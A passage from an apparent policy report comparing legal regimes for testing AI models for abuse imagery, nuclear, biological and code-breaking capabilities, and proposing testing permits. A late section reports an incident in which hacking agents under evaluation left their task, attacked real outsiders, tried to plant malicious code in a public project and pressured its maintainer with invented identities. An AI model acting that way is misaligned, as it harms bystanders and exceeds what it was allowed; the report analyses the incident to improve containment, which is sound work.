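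No report identifies a law that would have made the request binding. The Commerce Department, not NSA, has traditionally guarded against the spread of American cryptography. The "born secret" rule applies to nuclear information, not codes. The government's ordinary classification rules mainly cover information it owns, produces or controls, which would not normally include a private company's mathematics, though that could change if the company did the work jointly with NSA. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it.

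NSA may want something firmer. Reuters reports that the agency has shared proposed rules with the companies. People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography would need a US security clearance, NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would have to limit what commercial users can find. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how many companies they would cover. A clearance requirement would be the tightest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

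### What a pause gains and loses

The case for a pause is that the world needs time to replace its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to quantum-resistant standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Most hospitals and town councils have less money and expertise, and are likely to take longer. Until the slower organisations have moved, anyone who steals or rediscovers the attack could use it against them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a 6 December podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

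Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued the opposite in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She supports careful disclosure but not slower research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement and added that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, which seems inconsistent with reports that both companies had stopped looking. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said.

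Soghoian is probably right about a permanent monopoly, but the pause could be worthwhile even if it delayed a rival by only a few months. The length of the delay depends on how close the rivals are. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese laboratories are working on the same problem, the pause has already used up most of the American lead.

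The pause may also stop researchers from testing the replacements. Anthropic's attack on HAWK shows the value of this research, because it exposed a weakness in a scheme still under consideration, before anybody depended on it. Green argued, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is choosing new ones anyway. If the request had covered only algorithms already in wide use, it would have kept much of this benefit. The published accounts do not show whether NSA made that distinction.

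It is also unclear whether the pause covers the safety tests that companies run before releasing a model. These tests are hard to separate from the paused work, because the direct way to find out whether a model can break a cipher is to ask it to break one, and a successful test produces the attack. Testers can use a proxy, such as a cipher with fewer rounds or a shorter key, as cryptographers have long done. But a good method against the weaker version often teaches people something about the full one, so this proxy is riskier than growing a safe virus in place of a dangerous one.

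If the companies have stopped these tests, they will release models without knowing how well those models break codes. They could still block requests about cryptography, and their new safeguards seem intended to do so. Those safeguards will also hinder university cryptographers whose job is to attack widely used ciphers and whose questions look much like a criminal's.

NSA has mixed interests here too. Seeing every serious result first would help it warn the operators of vulnerable systems. It gave such a warning in December, when it urged operators of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption sooner and to make their algorithms easier to replace (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But the agency also breaks codes to collect foreign intelligence, and an unpublished weakness is useful for that. This is a reason for another body,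 such as NIST, to see the results at the same time.

### Britain's turn to test

Britain created UK AISI in 2023, and the leading developers have voluntarily let it test many of their models before release. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed Politico's account the next day.

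A senior American official gave Politico two reasons, one of which was security. As Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) summarises it, the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since whoever has it first can find the flaws first. But it only justifies giving Americans access first, not shutting out an ally's testers altogether.

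The official's other reason was "because they're American companies". According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, President Trump had similarly said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. This objection to foreign oversight applies regardless of how secure American systems are.

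The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy was unpublished and had not previously kept UK AISI from testing models before release. Perhaps American officials had always reviewed each model first and finished in time. UK AISI may get only days with a model, so even a short American review could leave it no time to test.

The only test that Britain clearly missed was of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access. British testers could not use an ordinary account instead, because the model was not on general sale.

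It is less clear what happened with later models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, notes that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. By then it was too late to test them before release. UK AISI could presumably have tested the public versions like any other customer, but it would not have had the special access that developers can give, such as a version without safeguards.

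On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, gives no explanation from the administration or the companies, but interprets the change as a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that Britain was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation. The newspaper reports of the request and its reversal appeared seventeen days apart, but Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first.

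Again, nobody cited a legal basis. The Commerce Department could have tried another export letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but it did not need to. Because the testing was voluntary, the institute had no enforceable right to the model, and Anthropic broke no promise to the public by withholding it.

### Why not use a licence?

Officials can stop research they think is dangerous sooner by calling a few executives than by writing a regulation. Changes to the select-agent list take years, and even a single export licence can take weeks. NSA's request reportedly had an effect at Anthropic within a few months of the first private talks. Officials can also easily withdraw a request, as the British episode shows, and adapt it to each company.

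A request can also be kept secret, which is an advantage when a published rule against studying a particular algorithm would show foreign intelligence services which one to attack. But the government can publish the fact of a restriction without the technical detail, as the Department of Energy must when it classifies a private person's nuclear work. NSA could similarly have announced that it had asked certain companies to pause, and said when it would review the request.

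Without such a notice, outsiders cannot count the requests. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models, and occasionally slows them, more than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of how the government handled the encryption findings. When a company stops publishing on a subject, researchers cannot tell whether it lost interest, its lawyers objected or an official asked it to stop.

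People who apply for an export licence can read the criteria. In December 2026, a cryptographer at Google had none to consult, no end date for the pause and no decision to appeal. One of Anthropic's customers could sue over the June export letter, but a company's decision to comply with a government request is much harder to challenge, especially for UK AISI or a foreign researcher, since the government had not asked them for anything.

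A company may legally refuse such a request, but the two companies in the British episode had reason to be careful. Anthropic had already faced the June export letter and the Pentagon's supply chain designation that year, and an executive will remember those measures when the same government makes a polite request. No report links either measure to the autumn requests, and the companies may have agreed because they shared the government's worries.

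A company that confines its code-breaking work to a small team, as NSA reportedly asked, also doesn't gain the legal protection of a licence or permission under any other law. An informal understanding with NSA does not bind the Commerce Department, so the deemed export rules may still apply if a foreign member of that team reads a controlled result.

NSA's proposed rules are strict, but they could improve on the request if the government published them. Companies and foreign cryptographers could then see who was covered, ask for exemptions and challenge the rules in court. As of 7 December, only the companies had seen the proposals.

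## What the six cases share and where they differ

The six cases differ most in who can approve a test and in what the approval covers.

| | Abuse imagery (UK and US) | Nuclear information (US) | Select agents (US) | Export controls (US) | Anti-circumvention law (US) | Informal requests (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law prohibits | Making, possessing or sharing the images | Disclosing Restricted Data | Holding or transferring listed germs and toxins without registration | Releasing controlled information to foreigners without a licence | Bypassing a lock on a copyrighted work | Nothing in published law; officials ask companies to hold back research or access |
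| What triggers liability | The image, and in the US perhaps the attempt | The content, plus what the person intends or expects | Physical possession, including some genetic material | The content, plus the recipient's nationality or location | The method of access | No known liability |
| Who can permit a test | UK: the Secretary of State, once regulations exist. US: nobody | The Department of Energy | CDC or the Department of Agriculture, after FBI checks | The Commerce or State Department | The system's owner, or the Librarian of Congress by exemption | The officials who made the request |
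| What the permission attaches to | UK: a person or organisation | Cleared people and an approved computer system | An institution, with named people, agents and rooms; each transfer needs its own approval | Transfers of described information to particular recipients | A researcher or project (owner's consent); a class of works (exemption) | A company, a team or a model |
| How long it takes | UK: unknown | No published timetable; the first pilot ran for ten months | Sometimes more than a year | A month or more for a first licence | Owner's consent can be immediate; exemptions come every three years | No set time |
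| Who sees the results | UK: authorised testers; regulations may add others | Cleared officials; the company gets a filtered version | The laboratory and its partners | Americans, and licensed foreigners | Usually anyone | The company and the agencies it tells |
| Penalty for a breach | US: 5 to 20 years for producing an obscene image. UK: prison for the offence, perhaps only a fine for breaking a condition | Prison; a court may also block a release | Up to five years for some transfers; loss of registration | Civil penalties even without fault; prison in serious cases | A lawsuit; up to five years for wilful commercial breaches | None in law |

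American abuse-imagery law is alone in combining long prison terms with no authority able to approve a private company's test.

Outside evaluators may get less than a week with a new model, so it matters whether they can get legal permission in advance. A laboratory can register before the model arrives, and a British tester may one day be able to obtain an authorisation by then too. An export licence is harder to apply for in advance because the applicant has to describe information that the model has not yet generated.

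### One model, two offices

Suppose a developer in California hires an evaluation firm to test an unreleased model that produces text and pictures. The firm has British staff in London and, in San Francisco, American staff and a South African virologist on a work visa. The tests are meant to show whether the model will make child abuse images, reveal nuclear secrets or help someone produce a dangerous pathogen, and how easily users can get past its safeguards.

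| Test | Permission needed in London | Permission needed in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for abuse images | Ministerial authorisation, unavailable until Parliament approves regulations | None can be had |
| Scoring nuclear answers against secret facts | Help from government experts who know the secrets | The Department of Energy's agreement to take part |
| Asking how to produce or weaponise a pathogen | US authorisation to receive some answers from California | None for Americans; US licences for the virologist |
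| Growing a listed pathogen to check an answer | Whatever Britain's own pathogen controls require | Federal registration of the laboratory |
| Jailbreaking the safeguards | The developer's consent | The developer's consent |

Even if ministers make the regulations and authorise the London office, the defence would not cover offences under American law, because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists only offences under the law of some part of the United Kingdom. If the London team sends its prompts to the developer's servers in California, the image is generated there, and the developer may have committed a federal crime by helping to produce it. Running a copy of the model in Britain would be safer, but the developer would then have to hand over the trained parameters of an unreleased product.

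The London team cannot send any pictures to California. It could send a success rate, and perhaps the prompts that worked, because US federal law covers the images but not instructions for making them, as Mai and colleagues point out. In England, the same prompts might be illegal to possess outside the authorised team, because the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" extends to material that helps people create AI-generated abuse images. The developer's engineers in California might therefore lawfully hold prompts that an unauthorised Londoner could not, but they would risk prison if they entered one to test their repair.

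Moving testers between offices doesn't help much. A British tester who flew to San Francisco would be subject to American law there, even with a British minister's authorisation. Once the British offence of making an abuse-image generator is in force, it will also apply to British nationals and companies abroad. An American could join the team in London, since section 111 sets no nationality rule, but would want advice about US federal law before returning.

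The nuclear test requires putting the model in yet another place. NNSA's experts questioned Claude inside a Top Secret system, and the firm's staff would have little part in a similar test. They could ask nuclear questions in San Francisco, but could not tell a real secret from a plausible invention. They should not email an answer that looks accurate to London, because the Atomic Energy Act treats even an ally as a foreign nation. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations, federal rules let private "access permittees" handle Restricted Data. Even with a permit, the firm could not tell uncleared colleagues what it had found.

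The firm can do most of the biological test in writing, with its American staff asking the questions and marking the answers. Unless the firm has licences, export rules prevent it from sharing some answers with their British colleagues and most of the unpublished ones with the virologist, who may be the best person there to judge them.

Jailbreaking looks like the simplest case because the developer hired the firm and can consent in writing, but that consent covers only the attempt to get past the safeguards. A tester who tries a hundred general-purpose jailbreaks on an image model may get a child abuse image without wanting one. The US federal defence for possessing fewer than three such images wouldn't cover producing it.

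All of this assumes the developer is willing to send an unreleased model abroad. UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 in autumn 2026, and a private firm in London would have no stronger claim to such a model. As the law stood in early December 2026, the firm could finish the jailbreaking test and most of the paper biology test without any government's help, provided the virologist took no part.

### Harm now or harm later

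An abuse image does harm by existing, at least when it shows a real child. Mai and colleagues write that generating a new image is itself a revictimisation, and they treat this as the feature that separates sexual imagery from other misuse of AI. Weapon instructions harm nobody until somebody acts on them, so an evaluator could produce accurate pages about a pathogen, store them securely and destroy them without harming anyone. Pictures of an abuse victim would harm the victim even if the evaluator handled them the same way.

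A weapons tester's main duty is to limit how many people read the output. An image tester must also limit how many images the model produces and choose what they depict. The two cases are more alike when the child depicted is invented, because most of the remaining danger then depends on who sees the picture.

*Position* compares CSAM with government secrets and medical records, and finds neither a close match. Officials can give someone access to secrets by granting a security clearance, but no equivalent exists for CSAM. Medical privacy law restricts who may see a record, but creating one is legal and reading one is not inherently traumatic. *Position* also calls CSAM the only media that is illegal to create, possess or distribute in the United States. This claim was slightly overstated when published in July 2026, because the Supreme Court had already protected some computer-generated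 images, and the *Anderegg* ruling in August weakened it further.

The cases also differ in how much public availability matters. The Department of Energy considers whether experts already know a nuclear fact before deciding to protect it. Commerce may relax export controls on an item when foreign suppliers offer something comparable, and a proposal in Just Security would have the agencies apply the same thinking to what foreign AI models can produce. This makes sense for information, because one more copy of a public fact gives a weapon maker nothing new. It does not make sense for child abuse imagery, where the presence of similar pictures online should not excuse another.

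Nuclear law comes closest to treating the output as the harm, since Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists. Deseret News (2026) described a bill that would go further by defining an "AI nuclear incident" to include a model's generation of Restricted Data. The definition separately lists technical help that is likely to serve someone developing a weapon, so generating the data would count as an incident even without such help. Incidents are reported and investigated, but the definition alone would not make a tester a criminal.

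Lawyers have also begun to ask whether a model itself could count as a nuclear secret or as child abuse imagery. Zhang and Henderson raised the first possibility. Under British and American guidance, data that someone can convert into an abuse image is equivalent to the image, and Mai and colleagues consider whether such data could include a model. They are doubtful, because a zip file corresponds to one exact picture and a model usually doesn't. One study they cite looked at 350,000 of the most-duplicated pictures in an image generator's training data and recovered only 109 near copies. If a court accepted either theory, an evaluator could be holding a nuclear secret or contraband just by having a copy of the model.

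### Who can tell that the model has failed?

An engineer with no special training can usually recognise an abuse image. This makes the British model workable in principle, because an authorised company can run the test and judge the results without a government scorer.

Some images are harder to judge. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) report in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that IWF analysts examined suspected AI-generated images from one dark web forum and classified 27 per cent as illegal under British law. The British power also covers fake intimate images of adults, where the law may depend on whether the person exists. Mai and colleagues found no settled standard for how closely a generated face must resemble a real person, and some evidence that software and people judge likeness differently. A tester who gets a nude image of a stranger may be unable to tell whether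 that person exists.

In biology, the company needs an expert to judge the model's answers, and it can hire one. In the nuclear case, the expert knows the answer but is not allowed to share it. Results in cryptography are easier to judge than in either of these fields, because outsiders can often check whether an attack works. Jailbreaks are also easy to recognise, though it may take an expert to judge whether the forbidden answer is any good.

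Like abuse images, code-breaking is therefore easier to recognise than dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons or pathogens. Even if a minister authorised a private company to test for nuclear knowledge, the company would need the government to assess the answers.

### How good are the substitutes?

The Tech Coalition, an industry body, suggests in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* that companies concentrate on content and scenarios they can test lawfully. Most companies can do this, but it leaves a large gap. According to Mai and colleagues, results from harmless stand-ins might not transfer to prohibited material because a model may represent the two differently, and because offenders may adapt models in ways that researchers working with stand-ins don't imitate.

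*Position* shows how sensitive a proxy test can be to the amount of training data. In its experiment with hair colour and glasses, the model combined the two features in about 0.1 per cent of its ordinary outputs with 750 training pictures of people in glasses, and in 1.5 per cent with 1,000. A developer who tested with slightly too little data could conclude that the model lacked this ability. Mai and colleagues want authorised organisations to repeat proxy tests on real material, which would at least show which substitutes to trust.

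One kind of test for abuse imagery produces no pictures. Researchers have fed random noise through image models and classified the resulting internal activity to detect small add-on files specialised for CSAM. This could help the police or a model-sharing website examine a suspicious file. It is less useful to the evaluation firm, because its client has built a general-purpose model.

Biological substitutes work better, at least when a novice fails with them. Public physics questions are a very poor test for nuclear secrets, and a shortened cipher is a good but risky substitute.

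Some dangerous capabilities can be tested without a substitute. *Position* observes that researchers can legally write malware and train safeguards on it, and that leading AI companies do so. For prompts for sexual extortion, it finds the legal position and the effect on staff much less clear. The strongest practical argument for authorising abuse-image tests is that the substitutes are poor. That argument has little force in cyber testing, because a tester with permission to attack a test network can run a real attack.

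### Free speech and the limits of each ban

A tester has no reason to apply for permission if the ban is invalid, so in the United States the value of an authorisation depends partly on the First Amendment.

The First Amendment has limited the American ban on invented abuse images for more than twenty years. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn (2024) warned that it would constrain prosecutions as image generators improved, and the *Anderegg* ruling on possession at home proved her right. However, the Justice Department reports in *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* that a federal court rejected an Ohio man's First Amendment challenge to charges of receiving and possessing obscene AI-generated images, and that a jury convicted him. Neither decision would let a company test whether its model can produce such images. Britain has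 no First Amendment, and its ban covers even unrealistic drawings of child abuse, without requiring that they meet the American obscenity test.

The nuclear ban could be more vulnerable when it applies to private people, because no appeals court has settled the question that the hydrogen bomb article raised. An evaluator refused permission to publish a model's answers could argue that *The Progressive* should have won in 1979. But a company would be taking a big risk if it tested that argument with a bomb design, and a judge might well be as worried as Warren was.

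Export controls mostly avoid conflict with free speech because they exclude published information. Select-agent rules concern physical samples more than speech. Section 1201 limits how people may access a work, and the Register of Copyrights' view that jailbreaks don't circumvent access controls removes most of the dispute for testers. Informal requests are the hardest to challenge on free-speech grounds because the company has agreed to keep quiet.

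### What the tester may publish

An abuse-image tester can report a failure rate that readers will understand without showing anyone a picture. Reporting is harder for a nuclear tester, because even a score can confirm that particular answers were right. Publishing a rate is easy in biology, and Hong and colleagues, for instance, gave detailed results from their trial with harmless materials. The Law Reform Institute published the result of its weapons test but not the categories of weapon.

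Publishing even a bare failure rate for abuse images is risky, because offenders can use it to choose a model. *Position* describes the same problem with published safety documentation, which helps both careful users looking for protected models and offenders looking for unprotected ones.

Computer security researchers who find a flaw tell the maker first and publish after it is repaired. Mai and colleagues doubt that this practice will transfer to sexual imagery. Generative AI misuse has no established coordinating body like those that handle software flaws, and many of the people responsible don't want to fix the problem. An operator whose app undresses people in photographs makes money from the capability the researcher has discovered, so a private warning would only help the operator avoid detection.

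That objection applies to a service built for abuse. It is weaker for the hypothetical firm, whose client can strengthen the safeguard and has good reasons to do so. The larger difference is whether the material can be published after a repair. The cryptographers who broke HAWK could publish their method because nobody yet relied on it, and a secret attack on today's encryption should become publishable once the world has replaced that encryption. No repair will make an abuse image publishable, and a workable pathogen recipe stays dangerous after the model that wrote it is gone.

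### Which features carry over

Nuclear information has the most in common with abuse imagery. The law restricts both from the moment a model produces them, and testing with harmless substitutes reveals little about the real capability. Both also require someone to authorise a small group to see material that the public may not. They differ in scoring, because a minister's approval would let a company make a nuclear test but not understand the result. They also differ in criminal liability. A careful nuclear tester who harms nobody and keeps the answer secure probably commits no crime, so nuclear testers mainly need access to experts rather than a legal defence.

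Secret code-breaking research is similar too, in that testers can recognise success and the most informative test produces the dangerous thing itself. But there is no published prohibition to exempt testers from, so their legal position depends on what officials have privately asked the company to do.

A biological test on paper and the British scheme both require vetting staff and containing the results. They differ in nearly every other way that matters, because American staff can already run the biological test and foreign experts need permission only to read certain answers. Britain's choice of whom to authorise is therefore a much more useful comparison than the crime it would excuse.

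Select-agent law also holds that a good motive does not excuse possessing forbidden material without approval. Unlike the British scheme so far, it has working inspectors. But the danger comes from an organism that might infect someone, and a laboratory can meet the rules with locks, training and records. Those measures would not answer the objection that a picture of a real victim wrongs the victim even if it is kept locked away.

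Anti-circumvention law has almost nothing in common with the other cases except the difficulty of telling a tester from an abuser, since both send the same messages. The developer can solve that by agreeing to the test beforehand, without involving a minister.

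## Extending authorised testing to other prohibited capabilities

Section 111 of the British Act exempts approved testers from particular offences and lets ministers attach conditions to the approval. A similar exemption for nuclear weapons, pathogens or hacking would often be useless because the testing is already legal. A company that attacks its own practice network, for example, is acting lawfully. A nuclear tester mainly lacks someone who can judge the model's answers, so a permit would help only if it gave the tester access to such a person.

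| Capability | The tester's main obstacle | What a permit could usefully do | Who could grant it in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons knowledge | Only cleared officials can mark the answers | Provide official scorers and a classified system | The Department of Energy |
| Chemical or biological weapons, tested on paper | Export rules, if a tester is foreign | Let named foreign specialists read the answers | The Commerce and State Departments |
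| Growing a listed pathogen | Slow registration | Speed up approval for laboratories already registered | CDC or the Department of Agriculture |
| Hacking | The owner of the target must consent | Set rules on containment, and excuse nothing | The owner of the target |
| Code-breaking | A private request from officials | Replace the request with published terms | NSA, if NIST also sees the results |

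In theory, the export exception that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would achieve most of this for biological tests. The other fields need different arrangements, and governments and companies have already set up parts of them.

### Agreements with government testers

CAISI has had testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still-unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and participation by experts from other agencies. The approach NNSA and Anthropic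 worked out for nuclear questions could therefore extend to other companies and subjects.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave both institutes. They received models ranging from one with no protection to one with every safeguard working, so testers could develop an attack on an easy version and refine it against harder ones. They could also see how Anthropic's safety filters scored each message and read internal documents listing specific requests that the company prohibits. The testers eventually found a "universal" jailbreak, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only fixing that flaw. The company credits long collaboration for discoveries like this, which is a reason for a permit to cover a series of tests over a year or more, not a single session.

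These agreements give testers the developer's consent, which settles most questions under hacking and anti-circumvention law. But a company cannot lift a criminal ban, so a CAISI evaluator using an image generator without safeguards still could not lawfully ask it for an abuse image. The agreements are also voluntary. Kelly counted two occasions within a month in autumn 2026 when Anthropic did not submit a new model to UK AISI.

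An executive order of June 2026 set up another American process for models that are good at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies will measure models against a classified benchmark. If a model reaches the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model is released to the first "trusted partners", mainly firms that run critical infrastructure.

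### What can the new auditors test?

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its most capable models, a team that checks them, an outside "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees all this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists cyber attacks and biological and chemical threats among the risks. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

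In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. They also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

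A new Illinois law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Neither the accord nor a state audit law can protect auditors who run a federally prohibited test, because a voluntary pact, even one signed by the president, does not suspend a criminal statute, and neither Illinois nor Arkansas can excuse a federal crime. To find out whether an image generator blocks abuse images, an auditor can read the company's records, interview its engineers, try the prompt filter and run proxy tests, but cannot ask the generator to make one. A foreign member of the audit team may need a licence to read the model's answers about weapons. Without clearances, auditors can check that a company monitors conversations about nuclear weapons, but not whether its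 model contains nuclear secrets.

Even if the company promised to pay its auditors' legal bills, the auditors would still risk prison, so cautious audit firms will probably stay well within the law. Their reports should then state which controls they tested directly and which they checked only on paper, because readers will otherwise assume that every control was checked the same way.

Congress could solve this by attaching a defence to any federal audit requirement, so that a company ordered to prove a safeguard works would not commit a crime by testing it.

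### Which laws to lift

The British Act's list of offences is worth copying. A general immunity for "AI safety testing" would lead to arguments about what counts, whereas engineers, and later juries, can see from a list exactly what Parliament has excused. Ministers could add weapons offences to the list by regulation, but peers debated that power as one about sexual and abusive material, so Parliament should pass a new Act to extend it to weapons.

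An American list would have to override state law too, or a state prosecutor could charge a tester with something Congress had excused. Neither country's criminal defence would stop private lawsuits, and probably neither should, because a real victim ought to be able to sue a laboratory that leaks pictures of them.

The permit should also cover the acts a useful test requires. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that keeping dangerous data out of the training of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not last if someone trained a model further. Testers could not check for this if the permit let them question the finished model but not retrain a copy. The permit should also let engineers use dangerous results to repair the safeguards, which section 111 does not clearly allow.

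### Who decides, and who qualifies

Section 111 gives the decision to a Secretary of State. This suits abuse images because one department can understand the whole problem. In the United States, a single conversation about weapons may concern the Commerce, State and Energy Departments, and a company can't wait for each to decide in turn. CAISI, already the industry's main government contact on testing, could take one application, collect the other departments' decisions and hold them to a deadline.

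CAISI would need more money and stability first. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In November 2026 it had only an acting director, and two directors had come and gone since April. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

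Under the June order, the director of NSA both sets the standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists wants government-funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to make the technical assessment while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money.

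The same division would work for approving testers. An agency would publish the criteria, a research centre would inspect the applicant, and an official would decide. This would take longer than leaving everything to one office, but it would create a record, and a refused applicant could cite a favourable inspection report on appeal.

The order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation wants NIST to publish some, based on the functions an organisation performs. For testers, I expect the important criteria to be secure storage, staff screening, the expertise to judge the output and no financial interest in the result.

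A strict rule against testers with a financial interest would exclude developers, who need to test most often because they have to check each repair. The British government plans to include them. *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), a notice from the Christian charity CARE, describes the future testers as the technology industry and child-protection charities. One solution is to permit developers to test for faults and fix them, but rely only on outside testers to judge whether the finished model is safe.

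The authority should approve organisations in advance and then require them only to notify it of each test, so that paperwork does not use up the few days they have with a model. Small developers that cannot afford secure premises could hire an approved tester.

### The test that reached strangers

Permission to run a test does not determine what happens if the test goes wrong. In late July 2026, UK AISI compared two simulated networks on which AI agents practise hacking, using 122 runs across seven models. As a trusted partner of the developers, it had switched off the filters that normally block such work and left the agents' internet access on so that they could download tools.

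In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, which implies that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on alert people.

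Both developers had agreed to the testing, and the agents never broke out of the institute's sandbox, the sealed area that protects its other systems. But a developer or minister cannot consent on behalf of a third party. GitHub, which hosts the software project, had not agreed to the testing, and it confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute noticed on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and it stopped the tests within about an hour. It had not been monitoring the evaluation itself. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so agents wrongly believed they could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

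Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It is unclear how much a warning would have helped, because the institute could not be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

A permit should therefore require barriers that work even if the model ignores its instructions. The institute now plans to justify internet access each time, monitor tests as they run, and assume that a capable model may exceed its task. A licensing authority could make these steps compulsory for all tests of AI agents, and should review them with each generation of models. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. An authority that approved conditions once and left them unchanged for three years, as with a select-agent certificate, would risk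 the same mistake.

Testers also have obligations to the people they affect. UK AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, helped to remove what the agents had left behind and worked with GitHub to notify users. A permit could set a deadline for those steps and make the tester pay for any damage. It would also need careful wording, because section 111 covers acts done "in connection with" a test, and a court might read the same words in a hacking permit as excusing an attack on a bystander. Employees who followed the conditions should be protected from prosecution for what an agent did without their knowledge, but the institution should still be liable for the damage.

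### Reporting results and punishing breaches

A developer needs detailed results to repair its model, and the authority needs the testers' records to check that they followed the conditions. The public needs less detail and could be given facts such as the name and version of the model, who tested it, for how long, and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

The US government has recently published less than that. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish the voluntary framework behind the June order. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress began asking why in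 August. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy too. They have an obvious reason, since a company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen.

UK AISI's incident report is a better example. In it, the institute names the models, gives the number of runs and admits its own mistakes without publishing a working attack.

The British Act leaves open whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. A weapons scheme should settle this from the start. Careless record-keeping might lead to a fine or a suspension, while someone who copied a weapons protocol for private use would face the ordinary criminal law. The authority should be more lenient with testers who report their own failures. UK AISI found and disclosed what its agents had done. If that had automatically ended its testing, other institutions would have a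 reason to look less carefully for their own failures.

### Permits that stop at the border

A British authorisation is no defence to an American charge. The two governments could agree to recognise each other's testers, but both would probably have to change their laws, and the United States would first need its own scheme for abuse images. Trust between allies may also have limits, since the AUKUS exemption leaves out information about biological agents.

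Governments could more easily recognise each other's results. If an approved British team tested an image generator in Britain, an American regulator could rely on the failure rate without anyone in the United States generating prohibited images. The regulator would need to trust the British team's methods, which would be easier if both countries used the same published criteria.

This works only if the developer sends its model abroad. Anthropic was willing to give unprotected models to both institutes in 2025, but the White House's request in September 2026 showed that politics can quickly interrupt such cooperation.

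### Objections to approved testers

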